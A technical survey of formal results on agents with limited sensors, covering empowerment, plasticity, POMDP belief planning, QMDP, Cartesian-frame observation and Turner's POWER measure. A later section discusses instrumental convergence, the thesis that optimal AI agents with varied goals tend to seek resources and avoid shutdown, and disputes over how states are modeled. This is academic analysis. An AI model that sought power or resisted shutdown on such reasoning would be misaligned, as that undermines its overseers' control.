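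In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. Two of them later helped find a clear exception, described in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025). The paper uses a grid in which a three-cell bridge leads from a narrow strip on the left to open ground on the right. Water lies on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in has no empowerment from then on. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighboring cell.

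In this world, open-loop empowerment drops toward the middle of the bridge and rises again only after it. Most fixed sequences of steps end in the water because the agent can't correct for a gust. An agent that always moves to the successor with the higher open-loop score therefore stays on the left. With feedback, the score rises all the way across. The two scores are identical when there is no wind, and the gap between them grows as the wind gets stronger.

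Some of that gap may not come from control. Tiomkin and colleagues define *process empowerment* as the most information that the actions, together with the readings along the way, can carry about the final reading. Suppose a coin lands in front of an agent that can't touch it, and stays there. The first view of the coin predicts the last one perfectly, so the agent gets 1 bit of process empowerment without influencing anything. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that their measure includes such effects and describe a version that leaves them out, but they keep the original because they can compute it with an extension of the standard algorithm for channel capacity.

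### Influence in the other direction

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the directed information from its readings to its actions, the reverse of the direction used for empowerment. Plasticity measures how much the agent's observations change its actions, so an agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

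They then prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is mostly relabeling. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into a reading, so the two can swap roles. If Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's moves, and her empowerment is his plasticity.

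Directed information in the two directions adds up to the total information that actions and readings share. That total can't exceed what either sequence can hold. Over n steps, therefore,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ (number of possible actions or of possible readings, whichever is smaller)

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so everything the mouse sees is new information. In the far-right room, the lever alone controls the light. In the rooms between, both the lever and the coin have some effect. A mouse that picks its successor by empowerment moves toward the far-right room, the only one where it can learn nothing about the coin.

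The limit applies to what a particular agent does over a particular stretch of time, whereas empowerment, when used to rate successors, measures what an agent *could* do. A state with many options therefore doesn't by itself leave less room for learning. An agent can also alternate between influencing the world and responding to it. Empowerment and plasticity conflict only near the limit, and an agent that is low on both can raise both, as Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* reports from a talk by Abel.

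On the panel with the hidden switch, one agent presses button 1, looks at the lamp and then presses whichever button turns it on. Its second press depends entirely on what it saw, so it has 1 bit of plasticity. The lamp always ends up on, so its actions carry no information to the readings and its actual empowerment is 0. Another agent does the same, except that it first tosses a private coin to decide whether the lamp should end up on or off. Its actual empowerment is 1 bit, but its plasticity is 0 because someone who doesn't know the toss can't predict the second press from the first reading. This agent also uses what it sees, so zero plasticity doesn't prove that an agent ignores its sensor.

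Every agent also has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions determine what it will see. This includes an agent still finding its way around a fixed maze. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of readings on the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

Csaky proves a tighter limit for an agent connected to the world through one narrow interface. If everything that links the agent's actions to its readings passes through a record of at most b bits, the sum of its empowerment and plasticity is at most b bits. For example, an operator who controls a distant probe over a link that carries 100 bits a day must divide those bits between steering the probe and responding to it. The ways to avoid this limit, according to Csaky, are to widen the link, separate the two directions, or keep a copy of the relevant part of the world on the agent's side.

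### What the proofs assume

The proofs use finite sets of states, actions and readings, and a finite horizon. In a continuous world, a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions and every score could be infinite, so someone must first decide how finely to divide that world.

The inequalities are about true probabilities, but Capdepuy notes that an agent working from its own experience has only estimates of them. After a few trials, chance differences between readings can look like effects of the agent's actions, and its estimated empowerment can come out higher than its true state empowerment. The context inequality also assumes that the world states have the same probabilities on both sides, but in practice an agent that knows more behaves differently and ends up in different states.

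The data-processing argument holds only if actions affect the reading solely through the world state. A sensor that records the agent's actions violates this condition. If the agent in the lamp room has a memory of its last action, there are four possible readings but only two world states. A camera that the agent can turn also violates the condition, since turning it changes the picture without changing the room. The inequality holds again if the memory and the camera's direction count as part of the world state, but then the agent can raise its state empowerment just by looking around.

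Regret transfer requires the hidden part D for every available successor, including those the agent doesn't choose. Anyone with a full model of the world can calculate D, including an agent that has the model but lacks the sensor. An agent that has to build its model from its sensor readings may never discover that the dial exists.

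## Proofs about reaching a goal when the state is hidden

Most planning agents have an ordinary goal, such as reaching a printer, and value options only when they help reach it. A poor sensor harms such an agent differently, because it can leave the agent not knowing which action will earn the reward. Outcomes that look alike do no harm in themselves, since an agent with an environment-based goal gets its reward whether or not it can see the result. The proofs about this kind of agent establish what it must remember to choose well.

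### The problem and the belief update

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of world states, a set of actions, a set of readings and three functions:

- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of reading o when action a has led to state s′.

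The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which later rewards count for less. If the agent always sees the world state, the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that this is a property of the model and not of the system it describes. If predictions depend on the last k states, a modeler can restore the property by defining a larger state that includes all k. Sensor readings usually lack the Markov property. In an office building, an agent that reads "corridor" and steps forward can end up in different places depending on which corridor it was in.

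The belief state has it. After action a and reading o, the agent's new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summing over s

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states where the reading is likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal chance, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the agent only has to account for the sound when it updates its probabilities. If it hears the tiger on the left, its probability for "left" goes from 0.5 to 0.85. If it hears the same again, the probability becomes 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about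 0.97. A sound from the right would then bring it back to 0.85.

### Why the belief is enough

The central result about POMDPs is that two agents with the same belief can act the same way without loss, even if their pasts differ. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to earlier work in control theory and operations research, including papers by Åström and by Smallwood and Sondik.

The argument for a fixed number of steps is short. A plan is a tree: it gives a first action, then a next action for each possible reading, and so on. If the world starts in state s, plan p has some expected total reward V_p(s). An agent with belief b therefore expects

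V_p(b) = Σ b(s) V_p(s)

This formula depends on the agent's past only through the belief b. If two pasts lead to the same belief, each plan has the same value after either past, so the same plan is best after both.

The agent can therefore treat its beliefs as the states of a new, fully visible problem. The reward in that problem is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this doesn't reward the agent just for believing that things are going well, because the belief comes from a correct model and its probabilities match how often each state really occurs. If the model is wrong, the probabilities may not match, and the agent could expect high reward from an action that only misleads it.

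In these terms, a successor is a next belief. An action usually has several possible successors, one for each reading it might produce, and the agent weights their values by how likely the readings are. The agent can't judge an action by the next reading alone. In the row of four cells described earlier, it got the same reading after every step while its belief shifted toward the east end.

The best achievable value is a *convex* function of the agent's belief. Each plan's value is a straight line over the space of beliefs (or a flat plane, with more than two states), and the best achievable value follows whichever line is highest at each point. It therefore sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and rises toward the corners, where it is certain. Convexity implies that free information never lowers expected reward. A reading may lower the value, but the value after a reading is, on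 average, at least what it was before. The proof about context and empowerment used the same property of convex functions.

### Two corridors

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and opening the wrong door costs 10. The agent can reach both doors by either of two corridors. The short one is free. The long one costs 1 and has a sign at its entrance that names the right door. The place in front of the doors looks the same whichever corridor the agent took.

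Three planners have the same correct map but assume different things about what they will know at the doors. The QMDP planner, named after an approximation explained below, assumes that it will see the world state once it sets off. The belief planner works out what it will believe at the doors. The memoryless planner chooses each action from its latest reading alone.

| Planner | Rating of short corridor | Rating of long corridor | Choice | Expected result |
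|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 10 | 9 | Short | 0 |
| Belief | 0 | 9 | Long | 9 |
| Memoryless | 0 | −1 | Short | 0 |

The belief planner predicts a guess after the short corridor, which gives 10 or −10 with equal chance. After the long corridor, it predicts that the right door will be known, which gives 10 minus a penalty of 1. The QMDP planner assumes the right door will be known either way, so the only difference in its calculation is the penalty for the long corridor. The memoryless planner won't have the sign stored when it reaches the doors, so it predicts a guess after either corridor, and the long one only adds the penalty.

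The QMDP planner and the memoryless planner make the same choice through opposite errors. The QMDP planner overrates the short corridor, while the memoryless planner is unable to use the long one. The memoryless planner estimates its own prospects correctly, since it would average −1 if forced down the long corridor.

Both corridors bring the agent to the doors with the same reading and the same physical world state, since the prize hasn't moved. The only lasting difference is what the agent knows, so rating the doors by their reading or by the physical state would miss the reason to take the long way. A modeler could include the agent's memory in the world state, as Boutilier and colleagues' larger states allow, but that amounts to planning over what the agent remembers.

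### What it is worth to look first

If p is the agent's probability for the left door, its highest expected reward at the doors is |20p − 10|. This is 0 at even odds and 10 when the agent is certain. The sign takes the agent from even odds to certainty, which raises its expected reward by 10, so the agent should read the sign if doing so reduces its reward by less than 10.

The long corridor is less valuable when the sign is less reliable. If the sign is right with probability q, where q is at least 0.5, the long corridor has a value of 20q − 11. That value is 6 for a sign that is right 85% of the time, and the long corridor stops being worthwhile when q falls to 0.55. Prior knowledge also makes the sign less useful. An agent that already gives one door a probability of 0.95 expects 9 from the short corridor, the same as from the long corridor with a perfect sign, so above 0.95 it should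 skip the sign.

A belief planner needs no special rule for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both. For example, driving forward moves a robot, and if it crashes, it also learns that it is in a dead end.

In the tiger problem, an agent scores 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one has an expected value of −45, so an agent with one step left should listen, even though it can't use what it hears. It should open a door on its last step only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

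With two steps left, the best plan always begins with listening. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, which would leave the agent with one step and no knowledge of where the tiger is. With no limit on steps, and both doors equally likely to hide the tiger at the start, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

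### Expecting the uncertainty to disappear

*QMDP* is a shortcut for planning in a POMDP. It first solves the easier problem in which the agent sees every state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the present belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

This formula accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after one step. In the corridor example, the short route is worth 10 and the long route 9 wherever the prize is, so the averages are also 10 and 9. When the agent reaches the doors, the same formula gives each door a value of 0.

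A QMDP rating is never too low, since seeing the state can't reduce what the best plan achieves. But it can be too high by different amounts for different successors. Here it is too high by 10 for the short corridor and by 0 for the long one. Csaky's regret-transfer theorem, which dealt with bits hidden by a sensor, also applies with expected reward in place of bits. So the agent can lose at most the difference between the two errors, which is 10, and it loses 9.

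In the tiger problem, QMDP chooses to listen when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Listening has an immediate reward of −1, opening a door has an expected immediate reward of −45, and QMDP assigns the same future value to each. It would make the same choice if the sound carried no information. If we add a "wait" action that has a reward of −0.5 and provides no information, QMDP chooses to wait instead, because it always assumes that the tiger's location will be known at the next step. Waiting leaves the belief at even odds, so QMDP waits forever.

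The shortcut does well when the agent gets useful readings whatever it does. If both corridors had a sign and the planner could remember it, the ratings of 10 and 9 would be correct. The shortcut also needs much less computation than planning over beliefs. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar trade-off in a 1992 method by Chrisman, which ignores future uncertainty but produces a policy after little computation.

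Acting on the single most probable state is even cruder, because it also ignores the present uncertainty. In the tiger problem, an agent that did this would open a door even if it assigned probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to the tiger's two possible locations.

### Forgetting the sign

A *memoryless policy* assigns an action to each reading. Its weakness is aliasing, which Whitehead and Ballard showed can spoil what an agent learns in a row of eight states. Aliasing also causes harm in the corridor example, where the agent has a perfect map and nothing to learn. The doors look the same whether the sign said "left" or "right", so a memoryless policy must choose the same action in both cases.

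Moving the sign from the entrance to the far end lets the agent read it while facing the doors. The memoryless planner then rates the long corridor at 9 and takes it. The other two planners' ratings don't change. A reading is useful to a memoryless agent only if it arrives exactly when the agent needs it.

In a worse case from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, an agent leaves an office to look for a printer and may end up in either of two places that look like "hall" but need opposite moves. If it makes the same move every time it sees a hall, it can get stuck, and its average time to reach the printer is infinite. Choosing at random helps because the agent then always gets out eventually. The best memoryless policy in their example is to go east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise. In front of the two doors, however, randomizing gains nothing, because every mixture of left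 and right has an expected value of 0.

For both fixed and randomized policies, finding the best memoryless policy is *NP-hard*, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent can't avoid this difficulty by treating readings as states and collecting statistics on which reading follows which, because those statistics depend on how it behaves. When the agent changes its policy, it changes how often it visits each of the places that look alike, so the statistics it used to choose the new policy no longer hold.

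A little memory is often enough. If the agent remembers one bit, whether the sign said left, the long corridor is worth 9. It could also store its most recent readings, as long as they go back at least the length of the corridor. In the tiger problem, the agent only needs to track how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, and it never has to calculate a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues extract such small controllers automatically from the solution over beliefs. They also warn that the size of the problem alone does not limit the size of the best controller. Some problems that never end have just two states, but the best behavior in them still requires counting without limit.

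### Observation as conditional choice

The memoryless planner reads the sign, but its choice at the doors can't depend on the sign. Whether the planner "observes" where the prize is depends on how the word is defined. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's definition settles the question in terms of what an agent can do, without mentioning sensors.

The definition comes from the theory of Cartesian frames. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair of option and environment. A frame can be written as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment, where the agent chooses only the row.

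Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines observation as follows. An agent observes an event S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that gives the same result as a₀ in worlds where S holds and the same result as a₁ in worlds where S doesn't hold. Garrabrant's example is an agent deciding about an umbrella:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
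| Leave it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

An agent with all four options observes whether it is raining, but an agent with only the first two does not, even if it can see the clouds clearly.

The doors have the same structure. After the long corridor, an agent with memory can go left, go right, follow the sign or go the opposite way, so it observes where the prize is. A memoryless agent can only go left or go right, so in this sense it observes nothing about the prize, even though it read the sign. After the short corridor, no agent observes where the prize is.

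Before it picks a corridor, even the agent with memory fails the test, because it has no option that takes the short corridor and opens the left door exactly when the prize is there. Once it gives up the short corridor, it can observe the prize's location. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a step, in which the agent keeps only a subset of its options, a *commitment*. Choosing a successor can therefore reduce an agent's options while increasing what it can respond to.

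### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

An agent *controls* an event if one of its options makes the event happen in every environment and another prevents it in every environment. The agent with all four umbrella options controls whether it carries the umbrella and whether its choice suits the weather, but not whether it rains.

Garrabrant proves that no event is on both lists:

If Env(C) is nonempty, then Ctrl(C) ∩ Obs(C) = {}

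Here Env(C) is the set of environments in frame C, Ctrl(C) is the set of events the agent controls, and Obs(C) is the set of events it observes. Suppose the agent observes S, and in some environment (a column of the frame), option a₀ leads outside S while a₁ leads into it. The agent must then have an option "if S, do as a₀; otherwise, do as a₁". If that option leads into S, it must give the result of a₀, which is outside S. If it leads outside S, it must give the result of a₁, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so every column lies entirely inside an observed event or entirely outside it. But a controlled event has one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside it, so every column contains worlds both inside and outside the event.

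A companion theorem covers events that the agent can bring about but perhaps not prevent. If the agent can both ensure and observe such an event, the event happens in every world in the table.

Empowerment counts an effect only if the agent can both produce it and sense it. This is compatible with the theorem, which forbids controlling and observing the same thing, because the two ideas concern observations at different times. Garrabrant's observation is something the choice can depend on, while the sensor reading in the empowerment formula comes after the choice. For example, an agent that switches on a lamp controls the lamp's state when it makes that choice. In a second frame that covers only the agent's later choices, the lamp's state is already fixed, and those choices can depend on it.

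The definition has strange consequences. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent now controls nothing, because none of its options determines, in every environment, whether it carries an umbrella. It still counts as observing the meteor, since all its options have the same result when the meteor strikes. For the same reason, an agent with only one option observes every event.

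Observation is also all or nothing, so if the sign is right 85% of the time, the agent observes what the sign says but not where the prize is, even though the sign is still worth reading. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environments as future work, so their frames can't yet reproduce the belief planner's ratings.

Frames do help show which hidden details an agent doesn't need to observe. Garrabrant and colleagues describe someone who can ask for chocolate and otherwise gets an apple or an orange, and who likes the two fruits equally but chocolate more. If the table records only their enjoyment, the environments with apples become identical to those with oranges, so four columns reduce to two and the person loses nothing by being unable to tell the fruits apart. A sensor map also merges worlds, but it may merge worlds in which different actions are best, as happens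 in front of the doors. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to a question the statistician Leonard Savage raised about what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of the world is also the best in a fuller one.

### The cost of exact planning

Planning over beliefs is optimal in principle but often too slow. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. The tiger problem, with three actions and two readings, has 27 two-step plans and 14,348,907 four-step plans. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for some belief, and exact algorithms save time by discarding the others early. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 readings. With approximations, they got a very good solution to a hallway problem with 89 states.

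Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even with a known model and a fixed number of steps. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case, whatever the algorithm.

Planning with a hidden state is not always as hard as the worst case. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, point to a planning algorithm by Golowich and colleagues whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial when different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different probabilities for the readings.

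### When an agent can learn the model

So far the agent has known T and O from the start. An agent that must learn them also needs experience, and in the worst case the amount it needs grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The problems used to prove this have sensor readings that give no useful information about the hidden state.

Liu and colleagues exclude these cases with a condition they call *weakly revealing*. In its simplest form, it requires that two different probability distributions over states never produce the same distribution over readings. A number α measures how far apart the distributions over readings must be. With two states and a sensor that is right 85% of the time, α is 0.7. At 65% accuracy, α is 0.3. At 50%, it is 0 and the condition fails. If there are more states than readings, a single reading can't satisfy the condition, so Liu and colleagues instead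 require that a short sequence of future readings satisfy it.

Under this condition, they prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from an amount of experience that grows only polynomially. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then acts on whichever of these predicts the most reward. If the prediction is wrong, the new experience helps rule that model out. The guarantee doesn't cover computation, since the algorithm still has to solve planning problems that may be intractable.

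Related work by Efroni and colleagues assumes that a short stretch of the *past* identifies the state. The long corridor satisfies this assumption because the agent passed the sign a few steps earlier. The dark room with the dial satisfies neither assumption, since no past or future reading depends on the dial. The proofs by Liu and colleagues also assume that the reward is a known function of the reading. If the reward depended on the dial's position instead, the missing information could be decisive.

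Finding a good policy doesn't always require an accurate model, and recovering the model takes stronger conditions. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) bound how wrong a candidate model can be, given how well it explains the recorded data compared with the true model. The bound holds regardless of how the candidate was found. It is the first finite-data guarantee that covers every parameter when there are more states than readings. Because the states are hidden, it identifies them only up to relabeling.

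For the simpler case, with at least as many readings as states, Zhang and colleagues assume the following:

- The readings are weakly revealing.
- No action erases the difference between starting states.
- The agent tries every action with some minimum probability after every reading.
- Its behavior keeps bringing it back to every state.

Opening a door in the tiger problem breaks the condition on actions because it puts the tiger behind a random door, regardless of where it was before. Zhang and colleagues show how to relax that condition so that it applies to the actions as a group. The agent that gathers the data can be memoryless, choosing each action at random with probabilities that depend only on its latest reading. Such an agent can't use the sign, but its data can still be used to learn a model for a belief planner.

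Zhang and colleagues report that a method by Russo and colleagues (2026) learns both the transitions and the sensor map over an endless run, with an average loss per step that shrinks toward zero, but only if there are no more states than readings. A method by Shaw and colleagues (2026) handles some problems with more states than readings, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without bound. Existing methods for endless problems mostly estimate the full model and then plan with it. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unclear whether near-optimal behavior requires such an accurate model, which bears on whether successful agents need a world model at all.

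## Proofs about power over world states, and the dispute over what a state is

The agents so far have either counted their options or pursued one known goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches by asking how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across many possible goals. They wanted to test *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. Their model is a Markov decision process, so the agent always sees the world state.

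### POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each world state a number. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from s under R, with reward multiplied by the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step. The average is over a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

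Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it picks the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. If it must return after each visit to the second state, it can collect that state's reward only every other step. Its POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 toward 7/12 as the discount factor γ rises from 0 toward 1.

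These values depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains a single reward function, which rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that holds whatever distribution one starts with.

### Swapping the rewards

The proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose the states beyond a right-hand door include a copy of those beyond the left-hand door, with the same layout, plus some extra ones. If going left is strictly better under some reward function, then swapping the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the agent can now collect on the right the same rewards that made going left better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards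 over the states, at least as many favor right as favor left.

This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. The same pairing shows that the right-hand successor has at least as much POWER as the left-hand one under most distributions.

An agent doesn't always choose the successor with more POWER. In one example, the first successor has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the first is the best choice only a third of the time. Every final state reachable from the second successor is also reachable from the first, but the route through the first is longer. The argument works best when each choice leads to final states that the other rules out.

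### Two outcomes against three

Turner later used a small example of such a fork, in which going left gives the agent two places where it can end up for good and going right gives it three. The agent maximizes its average reward per step, so only its final place matters. The swapping argument shows that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor going right. If each outcome gets an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/5.

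In a constructed variant, the reward depends only on the sensor reading. The three outcomes on the right all give the same reading, while the two on the left each give a different one. Only one of the three possible readings is on the right, so the probability falls to 1/3. The agent's map, its actions and the five world states are unchanged.

Turner's own analysis of limited rewards reached the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. One shape, a triangle, is on the left, and two, a circle and a star, are on the right, so at least 2/3 of the ways of assigning weights to the shapes favor going right. The table compares the three cases for an agent that barely discounts later rewards, when each reward or weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

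| What the reward depends on | POWER after going left | POWER after going right | Chance that the best is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Reading, right-hand outcomes alike | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shape | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Recording less about the world can therefore strengthen the preference for the right or reverse it, depending on which differences go unrecorded. Turner gives a case where it weakens a preference. Rewards over raw states might favor survival over death by a thousand to one, while rewards over a coarse set of two features split evenly between survival and death.

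The swapping argument can also fail when the reward depends on features of the state. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, which are zero or negative on the left and zero or positive on the right. An agent with two positive weights goes right and one with two negative weights goes left, and swapping the two weights changes neither choice. To avoid this, Turner requires that relabeling the states and then reading off their features give the same result as reading off the features and then relabeling the features.

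### The unread blog

All these counts assume that someone has decided what makes two outcomes different. Ofer, a commenter on Turner's work, objected that this decision can be arbitrary. He imagined a student who writes about their every action in a blog that nobody reads. If a modeler includes the blog's text in the world state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The graph of states becomes a tree, and if the agent always has the same number of actions, all its branches have the same structure. If the rewards for each state are also independent, all the states have equal POWER.

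Suppose the agent has two actions at every step, even in a locked room, where they only add a line to the blog. After n further steps there are 2ⁿ possible blogs in the locked room and 2ⁿ outside it, each with its own reward, so the agent loses nothing by being locked in. In the same way, a sensor that records every action makes empowerment equal across the map.

Turner first answered that the theorems don't cover partial observability and that they assume a finite number of states, while an endless blog needs infinitely many. But even if the blog stops after a fixed number of entries, two successors of the same state have identical trees ahead of them, so they still tie in the ranking.

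Turner's main reply was that the modeler cannot freely choose the model. A trained agent receives observations in one encoding, such as the set of possible Pac-Man screens, and sends out actions in another. These encodings and the way the game works together determine the model, provided that the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action. He said the encoding does not in fact split the "game over" state after a ghost catches Pac-Man into an astronomical number of different states, as a critic might suggest. If it did, he added, optimal agents really would tend to die at once, because dying would give them so many outcomes to choose from.

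### How far the reply goes

The reply works for Pac-Man, because anyone can inspect the program's input and check whether two endings give it different inputs. The same test applies to the fork with five outcomes. If the input is identical for all three outcomes on the right, a reward computed from that input must be the same for all three, and the relevant probability is 1/3. In the blog example, the text belongs in the model only if it is part of the agent's input, and in that case the tie is real.

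Turner's later results agree with Ofer on this last case. If goals can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, as many goals favor dying as favor surviving, and the tendency to keep options open disappears. If goals can depend on the history of observations but not on the actions, the tendency returns and is stronger than for ordinary rewards over states, because a surviving agent can have many more different histories of observations than a dead one.

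The reply is weaker when the present observation isn't enough to predict the next. In the dark room where each position of a hidden dial triggers a different sound one step later, the reading "dark room" doesn't determine what the agent will hear. Turner thinks the same point holds for models with hidden states. But in those models the encoding of a single observation isn't the whole state, so someone has to decide what else to include. The last few readings would be enough in some worlds, and a belief state would be enough in all of them. A complete record of past readings and actions would also be enough, but it would recreate the blog in the agent's own memory. Whether the successors tie then depends on which goals are plausible for the agent, which can't be determined from the encoding alone.

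Another commenter argued that the subjective decision is the choice of the agent's architecture, since this determines which states and actions are possible. Turner accepted that different designs give different models, but claimed that for the agents people actually build, the rest of the model is a matter of fact once the interface exists.

*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) separates the events that an outside observer can tell apart from the smaller set that the agent can. It shows that, under some technical conditions, one can simplify the world's dynamics without changing the agent's internal process. Watching that process therefore can't always reveal how many states the world has, and someone who knows the world in full still has to find out which states the agent can tell apart.

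Suppose an outsider believes that the agent's encoding separates all three right-hand outcomes with probability p, and otherwise separates none of them. If the reward depends on that encoding, the best outcome is on the right with probability 3p/5 + (1 − p)/3. This is above one half only if p is more than 5/8, so moderate doubt about the encoding can reverse the prediction.

Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, described extracting the right states from raw observations as an art performed by human designers, and proposed a formal criterion so that a program could search for them. A program that learns its own encoding may assign two outcomes to the same state early in training and to separate states later. Turner's reply then gives an answer for each stage of training but no single answer for the agent, and Turner doesn't say which stage matters for predicting what the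 finished agent will do.

### POWER and empowerment

Turner and colleagues also compared POWER with empowerment and made two criticisms of empowerment. The first is that it can depend on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps. Suppose an agent can step to either of two states, both of which lead straight back. After an odd number of steps it could be in either of those states, and after an even number it must be back where it started. Its empowerment therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0, however long the horizon, while its POWER converges to a single value as γ approaches 1.

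The second complaint is that empowerment measures control only over where the agent is at the end of the horizon, so it can miss control over the path. For example, two buildings each have a red room and a blue room on the first floor, with a garden and a terrace above them. In one building, the red room leads only to the garden and the blue room only to the terrace. In the other, both rooms lead to both places. In either building, an agent at the entrance can reach two places in one step and two in two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But only in the second building can it go through the red room to the terrace. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the entrance of the second building has more POWER at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

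Turner and colleagues concede that one could repair empowerment by measuring the information that actions pass to the whole path, which gives 1 bit and 2 bits in the two buildings. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is about achieving goals. But they compare the two measures in worlds the agent sees completely, and POWER's formula does not include a sensor. They leave partial observability to future work.

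### Options the agent doesn't know about

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues note that, by this standard, you have the power to win the lottery, because you could pick the winning ticket. They therefore define a second version that uses the best plan the agent knows for each reward function.

Their example is another fork, with two final states on the left and three on the right. The agent has an enormous number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to each final state. On the right, one action leads to the first final state, one to the second, and all the rest to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the first and second states on the right.

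With uniformly distributed rewards, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. For an agent that knows only the common actions, it is still 2/3 on the left but drops to 1/2 on the right. These numbers match those for the fork with three look-alike outcomes, even though no outcomes look alike here. A list of the rare actions would help this agent, but better cameras would not.

### Measuring what a person can achieve

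Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build such limits into a measure of human power. They propose it as part of an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase people's power without guessing what anyone currently wants. For one person in state s, the measure is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summing over possible goals g

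V(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, given what they know, how well they reason and what they expect others to do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one certain success counts for more than two successes that each have probability one half. If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, which matches empowerment in a deterministic world where each outcome is a goal.

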